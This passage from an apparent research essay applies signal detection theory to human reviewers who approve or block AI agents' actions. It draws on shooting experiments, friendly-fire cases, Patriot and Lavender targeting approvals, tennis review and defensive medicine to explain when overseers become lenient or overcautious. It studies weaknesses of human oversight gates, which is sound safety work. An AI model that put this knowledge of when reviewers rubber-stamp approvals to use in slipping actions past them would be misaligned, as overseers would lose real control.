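| Students, third study (2002) | 3.6 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| Denver civilians (2007) | 3.2 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Denver officers (2007) | 3.5 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Officers from 14 states (2007) | 3.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 |

None of the groups favoured shooting as much as the points justified. The students who earned a cent per point made a little over a third of the optimal adjustment, much like the participants in Zheng and colleagues' study who received unequal rewards for judging dots, while the officers made almost no adjustment.

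But the officers had little reason to adjust. For someone with a d′ of 3.5, moving from the midpoint to the best threshold would have earned about 10 more points over 100 trials, out of a possible 750. The officers also made so few errors that their thresholds are hard to measure. Someone who makes no errors gets a c of zero after the usual correction, wherever their threshold is.

All participants played for the same points, so no comparison group faced equal penalties. Those who leaned towards shooting might have done so anyway. The experiments therefore show that people fall short of the best threshold for these points, but not how far the points shifted their thresholds.

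Correll and colleagues designed the task to study racial bias, and the target's race had a large effect. Among the students who earned a cent per point, the threshold c was −0.24 for Black targets and 0.03 for White ones, although d′ was almost the same. This gap is about as large as the whole shift that the points justified, even though the points gave no reason to treat Black and White targets differently. In the later study, civilians also had a lower threshold for Black targets, while the difference among officers was not statistically significant.

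### Uncertainty and imagined danger

Thresholds can also move when the evidence gets worse but the stakes stay the same. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) had people play an infantry soldier in a first-person simulation and shoot only at enemies. Friends and enemies differed in their uniforms, equipment and behaviour, and in some blocks the experimenters made one of these cues unreliable.

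Participants' thresholds changed significantly, but their sensitivity did not. They became slightly readier to fire when the unreliable cue affected enemies and much more reluctant when it affected friends. They may have thought shooting a friend was the worse error, which would make sense for people who could not be hurt themselves. The shift is not entirely clear, though, because a change in threshold would normally affect both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and only the hit rate changed.

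The soldiers in Cantelon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, were more willing to fire when the camouflage was unclear, whether or not they faced a shock. They may have learned in training or on operations to treat doubtful figures as enemies, and so started the experiment with a low threshold for firing. But the experiments differed in so many ways that this explanation is only a guess.

Imagining danger seems to have an effect of its own. Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011), in *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, had 249 students listen to a recorded story and imagine being ambushed in a hostile city, seeing a friend ambushed and getting a chance for revenge, or visiting a foreign market. The students then saw faces on which an E for enemy or an F for friend flashed for 10 to 50 milliseconds. Half of the faces were enemies. The experimenters told the students that a face's sex,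 ethnicity and expression were unrelated to whether it was an enemy.

The average d′ was 1.26 after the ambush story, 1.17 after the market story and 1.07 after the revenge story. Becker and colleagues conclude that wanting to protect oneself sharpens the senses. But the clearest difference is between the ambush and revenge stories. The improvement over the market story is small, and participants only imagined the ambush, so they were not at risk.

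The ambush story changed which faces students called enemies, but barely changed how readily they said "enemy" overall. After the market story, they were biased towards calling angry faces enemies, whether the faces were Arab or Western. After the ambush story, this bias was stronger for angry Arab faces and absent for angry Western ones. An average threshold can therefore stay nearly the same even when people change whom they suspect. Similarly, an overseer who fears harm might become more suspicious of AI actions that merely look dangerous, without becoming stricter overall.

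### The cost of waiting

In most of these experiments, participants had to decide within about a second. Real police encounters can be as fast. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training*, a study of police cadets, describes an experiment in which suspects holding a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire. Officers who already had their guns aimed took 380 milliseconds to shoot back after the suspect began to move. An officer who waits for clear evidence may therefore be shot first, so even an officer who isn't frightened has a reason to fire early.

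The cadet study also cites research on Norwegian officers, who tended to hold their fire in real confrontations until a threat became an actual attack. The laboratory results would lead one to expect the opposite, especially since these officers faced far more danger than a plastic projectile or a mild shock. They may have waited because killing an unarmed person in real life has severe consequences for the officer too, while a wrongful shot in the laboratory leads to a small loss of points, a brief shock or nothing. Training and policy may also make officers hold back.

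An AI agent at an approval gate usually waits for the overseer's decision, so reading a command carefully takes time but doesn't normally expose the overseer to the harm it might cause. An overseer who fears what a command might do can reread it or block it, and both are safer for them than approving it quickly. The experiments that reward fast shooting therefore give little reason to expect hasty approvals from overseers who would suffer the harm themselves. If fear has a similar effect at a gate, it should make these overseers block more readily, because blocking protects them.

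## Friendly fire, remote operators and the approval of AI-proposed targets

In combat, shooting at friendly forces and failing to shoot at an enemy can both be deadly. Armed forces can prevent some friendly fire by requiring crews to wait for better evidence before they shoot, but waiting also lets some enemies through, and a crew under attack may be killed while it waits.

### Rules that trade one loss for another

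Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, and Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to look into the problem. The agency's report, *Who Goes There* (1993), presents total casualties as a U-shaped curve. As rules against friendly fire get stricter, fewer soldiers die from their own side's weapons and more die from the enemy's, so the total is lowest somewhere between the loosest and the strictest rules. The curve is only a sketch, but one infantry officer in Vietnam reasoned the same way. He accepted up to 5% casualties from his own side's artillery because he thought it better to lose 5% to friendly shells and 5% to the enemy than 15% to an enemy that shelling had not suppressed.

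Rules of engagement specify how crews should treat a target they cannot identify. Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show otherwise, because a single attacker can disable the ship. Fighters defending a wide area, as NATO planned to do in Europe, treat an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly, because later layers of defence can still stop it. A wrongful shot destroys a friendly aircraft in both cases. Only the harm from letting a hostile aircraft through differs, and the rules differ in the direction that the formula for β predicts.

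Those rules reflect losses to the whole force, but a tank crew also considers its own survival. The tank that shoots first has a large advantage, so crews generally assume that a threatening unknown vehicle is hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a Pentagon chart of this tendency. A shooter who feels safe waits until the target is almost certainly an enemy, while one in grave danger fires unless it is almost certainly a friend.

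The chart is illustrative and does not plot measured data, though some training data fit it. At the US Army's National Training Center, friendly fire was less likely at shorter ranges, where targets are easier to recognise, but very common at the shortest ranges. The agency attributes the close-range errors to the stress and confusion of close combat, which could have lowered crews' sensitivity as well as their threshold for firing.

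Soldiers also shoot their own side when they are in little danger. In many of the Gulf War cases, the shooter faced no imminent threat and could have taken more time. Poor coordination can also be a bigger problem than misjudging the target. The US Army attributed 45% of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam to poor coordination, 26% to misidentification and 19% to inexperience.

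### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected just in time. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The Navy released a heavily redacted report of its investigation in December 2025.

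According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. They had good reason to expect such missiles, because the carrier's strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen hours earlier and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Before the investigation came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three similar cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that ships defending a group under attack must destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly".

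That rule depends on friendly aircraft being able to identify themselves. They do this mainly through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio query, and Link 16, a data network on which aircraft report their positions. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening, according to Marine Corps Times. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems too.

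The operators on duty did not know about the IFF fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had just taken over in a shift change. Suppose, for illustration, that missiles never answer an IFF query and 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a fault hides the answers of 30% of friendly aircraft, silence is only about three times as likely from a missile. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will therefore fire on much weaker evidence than it thinks it has, even if it has chosen the right threshold.

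Several other causes had nothing to do with danger. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's attack. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", which means intervening firmly when someone else is making a mistake. The cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and had labelled the two jets "unknown". After the first reports that the ship was firing on friendly aircraft, the strike group's watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

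Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The investigators also thought that physical and psychological strain might have made it harder for the operators to understand what was happening. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a related effect in training, where gunners who had just come under simulated attack were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. But the Gettysburg case doesn't show how much the danger changed the crew's threshold for firing, because nobody can know what the same crew would have done on a quiet night.

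A real missile could have killed the captain and his crew, but a wrongful shot put his career at risk. The investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". He left the ship about a month later, after what The Washington Times described as a standard two-year tour. Eyer thought the captain's career was over, but the Navy has not published what penalties anyone received.

Less is known about the incidents in the Iran war. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). On 4 December, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what US Central Command calls "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Iranian drones and missiles had been threatening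 ships and American forces beforehand, and that it was unclear whether anything had directly hit the jet. Central Command is still investigating and has not explained what the other crew thought they were shooting at or whether their identification systems were working.

### Supervising the Patriot

The Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, comes closer to an approval gate because its software proposes the targets. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so doing nothing amounts to approval.

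During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both cases. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the Patriot's. The rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The operators' personal danger gave them a reason to approve the shot. If they had stopped it and the software had been right, the missile might have killed them, whereas a mistaken shot endangered only the Tornado's crew.

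The F-18 case had a different cause. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the Patriot's launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, one fired immediately, and its interceptor hit the F-18. The officer had not judged the evidence strong enough to fire, so a higher threshold would not have helped unless the officer also knew what the order would do.

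The Defense Science Board (2005), an expert panel, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. Patriot's largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The panel also found that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system worked very poorly.

It is less clear that the operators were too lenient given what they knew. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) has course slides that estimate the cost of failing to launch at thousands of lives and of launching wrongly at fewer than ten. Suppose that blocking a justified shot is 100 times as bad as approving a wrongful one. The Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so if operators stopped no other shots, 2 of its 11 proposals were harmful. In the overseer's terms,

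β = (9/2) × (100/1) = 450

An operator should then stop a shot only if the evidence is at least 450 times as likely to come from a friendly aircraft as from a missile. A clear IFF reply might be strong enough, but a vague sense that something looked wrong would not, so better identification would have helped more than greater suspicion. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold β would be only 4.5. Two incidents are far too few to estimate a base rate, but the example shows that approving almost everything can be sensible even for an operator who is in no danger.

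Two explanations of the Patriot shootdowns don't depend on the operators having been afraid. Hawley argues that operators were badly placed to provide meaningful oversight because they had long stretches of boredom, little time to act and too little training to know when the software was likely to be wrong. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the shootdowns and the USS Vincennes disaster to flaws in how the military buys and develops software.

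After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This took the decision away from crews at risk from incoming missiles and gave it to a service whose own pilots could be shot down by a Patriot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so the new rule practically took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so the war didn't test how much harm the stricter rule could do.

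### When the operator is safe

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that military robots have no reason to shoot first when they are unsure of a target, because they don't need to protect themselves. This is one of his central arguments for using them, and he adds that they feel no fear or anger. The argument about self-protection applies equally to a drone pilot at a base thousands of kilometres away, who can take longer to assess a suspicious figure without risking being shot.

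Critics worry that operators' safety makes killing too easy. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned in his *Study on Targeted Killings* (2010) that drone operators could develop a "PlayStation" mentality because they see the battlefield only through screens. Paul Kahn argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that soldiers are morally permitted to kill each other because each threatens the other, and that this justification weakens when one side takes no risk. His argument could be right even if remote operators identified every target correctly.

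Arkin and Alston disagree about which effect of distance matters more. An operator who can wait safely has less reason to fire early, but safety doesn't give them a reason to care about the person on the screen. Some operators clearly do care. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of US Air Force pilots and found that drone pilots had mental health problems at rates similar to other pilots, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience. But we can't infer from a pilot's distress after a strike how much evidence they wanted before it.

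The limited data on strikes do not favour remote operators. In *Changing of the Guard* (2013), Lewis and Holewinski report that drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. The underlying military study is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the two kinds of aircraft attacked similar targets. Differences in training could also explain the gap. The finding is evidence against the idea that operators' own safety is enough to protect civilians, but it doesn't show that being safe made drone crews careless.

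Comparing planned strikes with strikes to help troops under fire gives more support to Arkin's argument. Human Rights Watch found in *Troops in Contact* (2008) that planned airstrikes in Afghanistan rarely killed civilians, and that most of the civilian deaths came from strikes called at short notice, often to rescue soldiers under attack. The soldiers who called for help were usually in much more danger than the pilots, and they had strong reasons to want a strike even on weak evidence because a delay could have killed them. But planned strikes also allowed more time to study the target and estimate who was nearby, so better information could explain the difference as much as a higher threshold does.

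On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew leaned towards an attack even though it was safe in Nevada and had watched three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for more than four hours. The crew believed the people inside might be about to attack an American special forces team. *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (David Cloud, 2011) reconstructs the crew's conversations from a transcript. When analysts watching the video reported possible children, the crew doubted them, but it was quick to interpret ambiguous objects as weapons. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, which were carrying civilians. American officials counted 15 or 16 dead, and local elders counted 23.

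The Army's investigation blamed inaccurate reporting by the drone crew and failures by the ground team's commanders. The crew were in no danger themselves, but they were trying to protect other Americans. Moving an operator out of danger therefore leaves some of the pressure to fire if the operator identifies with people who are still at risk. However, the crew's distance did give other people a chance to correct the mistake, which they would not have had in a sudden firefight.

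### Approving targets that an AI system proposes

The best-known account of people approving AI-proposed targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. For *Lavender* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said a manual check of several hundred names had found that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

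The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and says analysts must independently verify each target. No public record shows how many proposals officers rejected or how many of those rejections were correct, so nobody can calculate the officers' sensitivity or threshold.

If the officers' account is accurate, the problem was mostly that they were not looking for the evidence they needed. Checking for a man's voice could catch a woman the system had listed by mistake, but would miss every man the system had wrongly listed. One officer told Abraham that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

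The reported 10% error rate could make such approvals look defensible to someone who weighed both errors equally. They would reject a name only if the evidence were at least nine times as likely for a wrongly listed person as for a militant. This threshold, β, would fall to 1 if killing the wrong person were nine times as bad as letting a militant go. The error rate also leaves out bystanders. Abraham's sources said that the military allowed strikes expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians for one low-ranking militant. Even if the target is correctly identified, whether such a strike counts as a miss depends on what the overseer is supposed to prevent.

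The people harmed by a wrongful approval were the target, their family and anyone nearby. A wrongful rejection could leave a militant free to attack Israeli soldiers or civilians, though probably not the officer who had rejected the name. The officer faced more immediate pressure from commanders, who, according to Abraham's sources, kept demanding more targets. Taking time over each name made it harder to meet that demand.

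The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has also aimed for very fast decisions. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) examines its use of Maven, a system that combines battlefield data and uses AI to help find targets. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. It compared its cell of about 20 people with one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The corps pursued this goal in exercises, so the figure does not measure how long officers spend on real strikes or how often they are wrong.

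An experiment suggests that people in no danger can defer to an AI system even when its advice is worthless. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues briefly showed participants images of enemies and civilians, then had them decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes. The AI system's advice was random, but participants changed their minds in most cases when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They had no real stake in the outcome. Because the advice was sometimes for a strike and sometimes against, the result suggests that participants became worse at telling enemies from civilians more than it suggests that they became generally more willing to approve strikes.

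### Which decision the danger discourages

Removing an overseer from danger has opposite effects depending on which decision was dangerous. For the Patriot crew that saw an apparent anti-radiation missile, blocking the shot was the risky choice. In the overseer's terms, they bore a large share of a false alarm (s_F) and a small share of a miss (s_M). Suppose those shares were a half and a twentieth. The formula for the private threshold gives

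β_private = β_social × (0.5/0.05) = 10 × β_social

The crew would need ten times as much evidence that an aircraft is friendly before blocking as would be best for everyone. A remote operator who bore a twentieth of both losses would need only the amount that is best for everyone, and so would block more readily than the crew.

A developer who runs a coding agent on their own laptop risks more by approving an action than by rejecting it. A remote reviewer who bears less of the harm from a bad action, but as much of the delay from a rejection, would therefore have a reason to approve more.

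## Deciding when someone else bears the loss

Remote reviewers have a selfish reason to approve, and how far they act on it depends on how much they care about other people's losses. Psychologists and economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people choose between a safe option and a risky one, for themselves or for someone else.

### Taking risks for other people

Experiments on taking risks for others have produced conflicting results. *I Choose For You* (2026) describes a 2011 experiment in which people took more risk with other people's money than with their own, and a 2009 experiment in which they took less risk for a group than for themselves.

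Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, disagree too. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) found that people take slightly more risk for others than for themselves. Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025) reports that the average difference was a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.10), which means that a random person choosing for someone else takes more risk than a random person choosing for themselves about 53% of the time. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) found no overall difference in 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Pavel Atanasov pooled 18 studies and found slightly more caution for others (d = 0.15), according to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*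 (2021).

The averages are small partly because they combine larger differences in opposite directions. Batteux and colleagues found that people took more risk for others in social situations and less in medical ones. With money, people took more risk for others when the options were described as gains and less when they were described as losses. In Atanasov's data, people were more cautious for others only when a loss was possible (d = 0.33). In some high-stakes imaginary scenarios in Polman and Wu's data, people were much more cautious for others (0.66 to 0.78 standard deviations).

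Most of these studies tested students or other lay people, and professionals may behave differently. Mayiwar gave 1,337 Norwegian financial advisers, managers and other employees a choice between a safe and a risky plan. For example, advisers chose pension investments for themselves or a client, and hospital managers dealt with layoffs that threatened their own job or a colleague's. None of the four experiments found a consistent difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else. They were large enough to detect the strong caution found in earlier high-stakes scenarios, but could easily have missed a difference as small as 0.10. The choices were also hypothetical.

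### Loss aversion

Most people dislike a loss more than they like an equally large gain, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion. If people feel other people's losses less keenly, they might approve risky actions that they would reject if the losses were their own.

*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) compared the risks people take for themselves and for others, using real money and a random sample of the Danish population. When nobody could lose money, participants made the same choices for others as for themselves. When losses were possible, they took more risk for others. The researchers suggest that emotion drives loss aversion, and that people feel less emotion when the loss is someone else's.

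This result is the opposite of Atanasov's and may depend on the statistical model. Vieider and colleagues (2016) reproduced it only when they analysed choices exactly as Andersson and colleagues had.

A small personal stake may also remove the effect. Füllbrunn and Luhan, in *Decision making for others*, measured loss aversion when participants chose for themselves, for one other person, or for both together. Loss aversion clearly changed when they chose for the other person, but not when they chose for both.

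Even if the effect is real, it would move an overseer's threshold much less than a selfish calculation would. Suppose a person counts their own losses double and another person's losses one and a half times. A miss, which causes a loss, then counts for a quarter less when it harms someone else, and β rises by a third. For an overseer with a d′ of 2, the threshold moves 0.14 standard deviations towards approval. If the overseer were selfish and bore all of the delay but only a twentieth of the harm, it would move 1.5.

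### What can replace a personal stake

In many of these experiments, the person choosing gains and loses nothing either way. The formula for the private threshold gives no answer for such a person, so the small average difference doesn't contradict it. The small difference suggests that people treat strangers' money much like their own when they lose nothing by doing so. But an overseer who has to put up with a delay to protect someone else does lose something. *I Choose For You* concludes that even unselfish people choose differently when they have "skin in the game" than when they have none.

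Concern for others can make up for much of a missing stake, even if it is weaker than self-interest. Suppose an overseer counts each unit of other people's losses as w units of their own. Their effective share of a miss is then

s_M + w × (1 − s_M)

If an overseer bears all of the delay and a twentieth of the harm, β is 20 times its correct value when w is zero. When w is 0.1, the overseer's effective share of the harm is 0.145, and β is about 7 times its correct value. When w is 0.5, β is less than twice its correct value.

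What people think they owe others also depends on the kind of risk. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) argues that people choose for others whatever their society values in that situation. Where people admire boldness, they take more risk for others than for themselves. The theory predicts the reverse for physical safety, where people value caution. By the same reasoning, an overseer might be careful with a stranger's medical records and relaxed about a stranger's draft website.

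When people know little about what someone else wants, they may choose a moderate level of risk. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, where the choices affected real recipients, cautious participants took more risk for a stranger than for themselves, and bold participants took less. Neither group changed its choices for a friend.

Fear of blame can also substitute for a stake in the outcome. In the worked example, where a miss causes 100 units of harm in total, an overseer who bears a twentieth of the harm loses 5. If a miss also carries a 50% chance of blame that feels as bad as losing 50 units, the overseer's expected loss from a miss rises to 30, and their β falls from 20 times too high to about 3 times too high. Unlike concern for others, though, fear of blame works only for errors that someone notices, and overseers can be blamed for either kind of error.

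*Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* tested whether blame explains choices made for others. The hypothesis was that people would choose sure gains for others to get credit, and avoid sure losses to escape responsibility. As predicted, participants chose more safely for others than for themselves when the options were gains, but there was no difference for losses.

### Tennis umpires under electronic review

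Tennis umpires do not win or lose points, but they can be embarrassed in front of a stadium. In March 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that locates the ball's bounce with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. A large screen shows the result to the players and the crowd.

The two kinds of wrong call have different consequences. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and the player's challenge succeeds, the player wins the point, as they should have. If the umpire wrongly calls a ball out, the call stops a rally that should have continued. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, which often angers one of the players.

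*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's tennis matches in which players could not challenge calls with 589 in which they could. Hawk-Eye was already recording the earlier matches, so the researchers could check the umpires' calls in both periods. Almost all balls are easy to judge, and umpires misjudged only 0.6% of them before review was introduced. The error rate was 14% for balls within 100 millimetres of the line and 33% for those within 20 millimetres.

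Once players could challenge calls, the error rate for balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line fell by an estimated 1.1 percentage points, although this could be due to chance. The improvement came from shots other than serves, where the error rate fell by 2.3 points, or about 17%. On serves landing within 20 millimetres of the line, it rose by 7.3 points, or 23%.

The type of error also changed. Umpires called "in" 43% of balls landing within 20 millimetres of the line before review, and 49% afterwards. The table shows the effect on the two kinds of error. Its first column is calculated from the overall rates the researchers report, and the second adds the changes they estimate. "Out" is the yes-response, so a negative c means umpires readily called balls out.

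| Balls within 20 mm of the line | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Balls in, wrongly called out | 40% | 36% |
| Balls out, wrongly called in | 25% | 34% |
| Threshold for calling a ball out (c) | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Umpires therefore wanted more evidence before stopping play. Almog and colleagues attribute this to the embarrassment of wrongly stopping a point. They found no evidence that organisers punished umpires for such calls, so the deterrent was probably psychological.

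To estimate this penalty, they modelled an umpire who finds it tiring to pay close attention. A correct call is worth 1 to the umpire and an uncorrected mistake is worth 0. A mistake corrected on challenge is worth 1, because the right result stands, minus the penalty for being caught. They used calls from before review to estimate how tiring attention was, then worked out what penalty would explain the calls made afterwards. They conclude that umpires came to care twice as much about wrongly calling a ball out.

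That figure is doubtful. The same paper says elsewhere that the cost of the most shameful mistake rose by "over 37%". The calculation for the closest balls also seems to contain an error. The model requires the probability that a ball was in, given that umpires called it in, which the paper gives as 0.599. But the reported error rates imply that 0.599 is the probability that umpires called a ball in, given that it was in.

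Signal detection theory gives a smaller estimate. The threshold shifted as much as one would expect if wrongly calling a ball out had become about 20% worse relative to wrongly calling it in. If umpires adjusted only a third as far as they should have, as people did when they judged dots for unequal rewards, it would really have become about 75% worse.

Umpires might also have shifted their threshold because they learned from the corrections. A moving ball tends to look as if it landed further along its path than it did, which makes umpires call too many balls out. The new threshold was close to the midpoint, where someone who cared only about accuracy would put it. This move should have slightly reduced errors on the closest balls, so it does not by itself explain why umpires did worse on serves. Their sensitivity may have fallen, or the matches may have differed in other ways.

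Two further findings bear on whether umpires were learning from their mistakes or avoiding embarrassment. Umpires increased their "in" calls more for balls hit by top-10 players (4.3 points) than for balls hit by their lower-ranked opponents (2.2 points). The top players mainly benefited from fewer wrong "out" calls, as one would expect if umpires especially dreaded angering famous players. But *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, a 2026 revision by Almog and colleagues, also examined how umpires' calls changed after corrections within a match. After a challenge overturned an "out" call, umpires called more balls in than after a similar challenge failed (by 11.5 points). After a challenge overturned an "in" call, they seemed to call more balls out (by 6.7 points, p = 0.078). Umpires would shift in both directions like this if they were learning from their mistakes, but also if they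 wanted to avoid repeating an embarrassment.

The comparison between periods also rests on only seven tournaments without challenges. Across all tournaments, errors on balls that landed just out rose by 14.5 points relative to errors on balls that landed just in. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the difference fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15).

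### Doctors who can be sued

Doctors have more to lose from missing a disease than from ordering an unnecessary test. A patient may sue over a missed disease, while an unnecessary test usually costs the doctor nothing because the patient or an insurer pays for it. The formula for β therefore predicts that doctors will order tests on weak evidence. Ordering extra care to avoid lawsuits is called defensive medicine.

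The effect of liability on medical care is hard to measure because, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) points out, there are few places where some patients can sue and similar patients cannot. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found one in the US Military Health System. Active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their family members could, and everyone could sue over negligent care at civilian hospitals. Patients who choose a civilian hospital may be sicker or healthier than those who don't, so Frakes and Gruber also used closures of hospitals on military bases, which forced patients to go elsewhere.

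Researchers estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview titled *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they say much of the reduction seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests. If those tests rarely helped anyone, the threat of lawsuits had made doctors more cautious than was best overall.

Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", and there are reasons for caution. Soldiers are younger and healthier than most hospital patients, so skipping a test may be safer for them, and a rare missed disease might not show up in the average outcome. Hospitals may also treat soldiers differently from their families for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, such as the need to return soldiers to duty.

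The effect may also be smaller outside the military. RevCycleIntelligence contrasts the 5% with a 2009 Congressional Budget Office projection that a package of liability reforms would lower costs by only 0.3% by reducing defensive medicine. Those reforms would have limited lawsuits without abolishing them, so the two figures may be compatible.

Fear of lawsuits does not always lead to more treatment. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2021) found suggestive evidence that doctors performed more caesarean sections when patients could not sue. One possible reason is that doctors can be sued over injuries from operating as well as from waiting, so liability pushes them towards whichever choice seems easier to defend in court.

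It is also unclear how much of the 5% comes from fear of losing money. When a patient sues over care at a US military hospital, the government is the defendant and pays any damages. The doctor mainly risks an investigation and a damaged reputation, so their position is closer to an umpire's than to that of someone who must pay for the harm.

### What carries over to AI approvals

Nobody in these studies approved or blocked an AI system's actions. In the tennis study, a machine checked people's decisions instead. An overseer who approves AI actions also responds to a proposal, whereas people in the risk experiments usually chose between two options that nobody had recommended.

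Experiments on choosing for others give some reason to doubt that an overseer will approve recklessly just because someone else would suffer the harm. On average, people take about as much risk for others as for themselves, and in some high-stakes scenarios they take less. But these experiments are weak evidence about an overseer in a hurry, since most participants did not have to give anything up to protect the other person. Participants could also see the risks plainly, while an overseer may have to read a long command to discover any risk.

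Overseers are also influenced by which kind of error visibly brings blame, and this can push them toward approval or refusal. A developer's colleagues may complain at once when a needless block stalls their work, but discover a leaked password months later, if at all. That gives the overseer a reason to approve more, much as umpires became more reluctant to stop play. If an employer instead investigates every harmful approval and never reviews needless blocks, the overseer has the same reason as a doctor to be too cautious. The overseer might pay for none of the damage in either case, so knowing who bears the financial loss is not enough to predict whether they will approve more or less.

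## How a threshold drifts with feedback, rare harm and shared responsibility

An overseer's first decisions depend on their instructions, what they know about the consequences and how much they care about other people. Later decisions also depend on how the earlier ones turned out. An overseer may be lenient from the start because needless blocks are worse for them than approved harms, or may start with a sensible threshold and become lenient because approving keeps turning out well.

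An average over many decisions doesn't show whether a reviewer started out lenient or became lenient, so detecting drift requires comparing early decisions with late ones. Even then, if a reviewer catches fewer harmful commands late in a coding session than early in it, the cause could be threshold drift or lower sensitivity from fatigue. Explaining the actual consequences of errors may help a reviewer who started out lenient, but one whose threshold has drifted may already know them.

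### Learning a threshold from results

The formula for β requires the base rate and the costs of both errors, which few people know. In *Signal Detection by Human Observers* (1998), the psychologist Ido Erev proposed a model of how people could arrive at a threshold without them. He called it cutoff reinforcement learning, "cutoff" being another word for threshold. It works as follows:

1. The person has a range of candidate cutoffs, from very strict to very lenient. Each has a weight, and the weights start out equal.
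2. For each decision, the person picks a cutoff at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and applies it.
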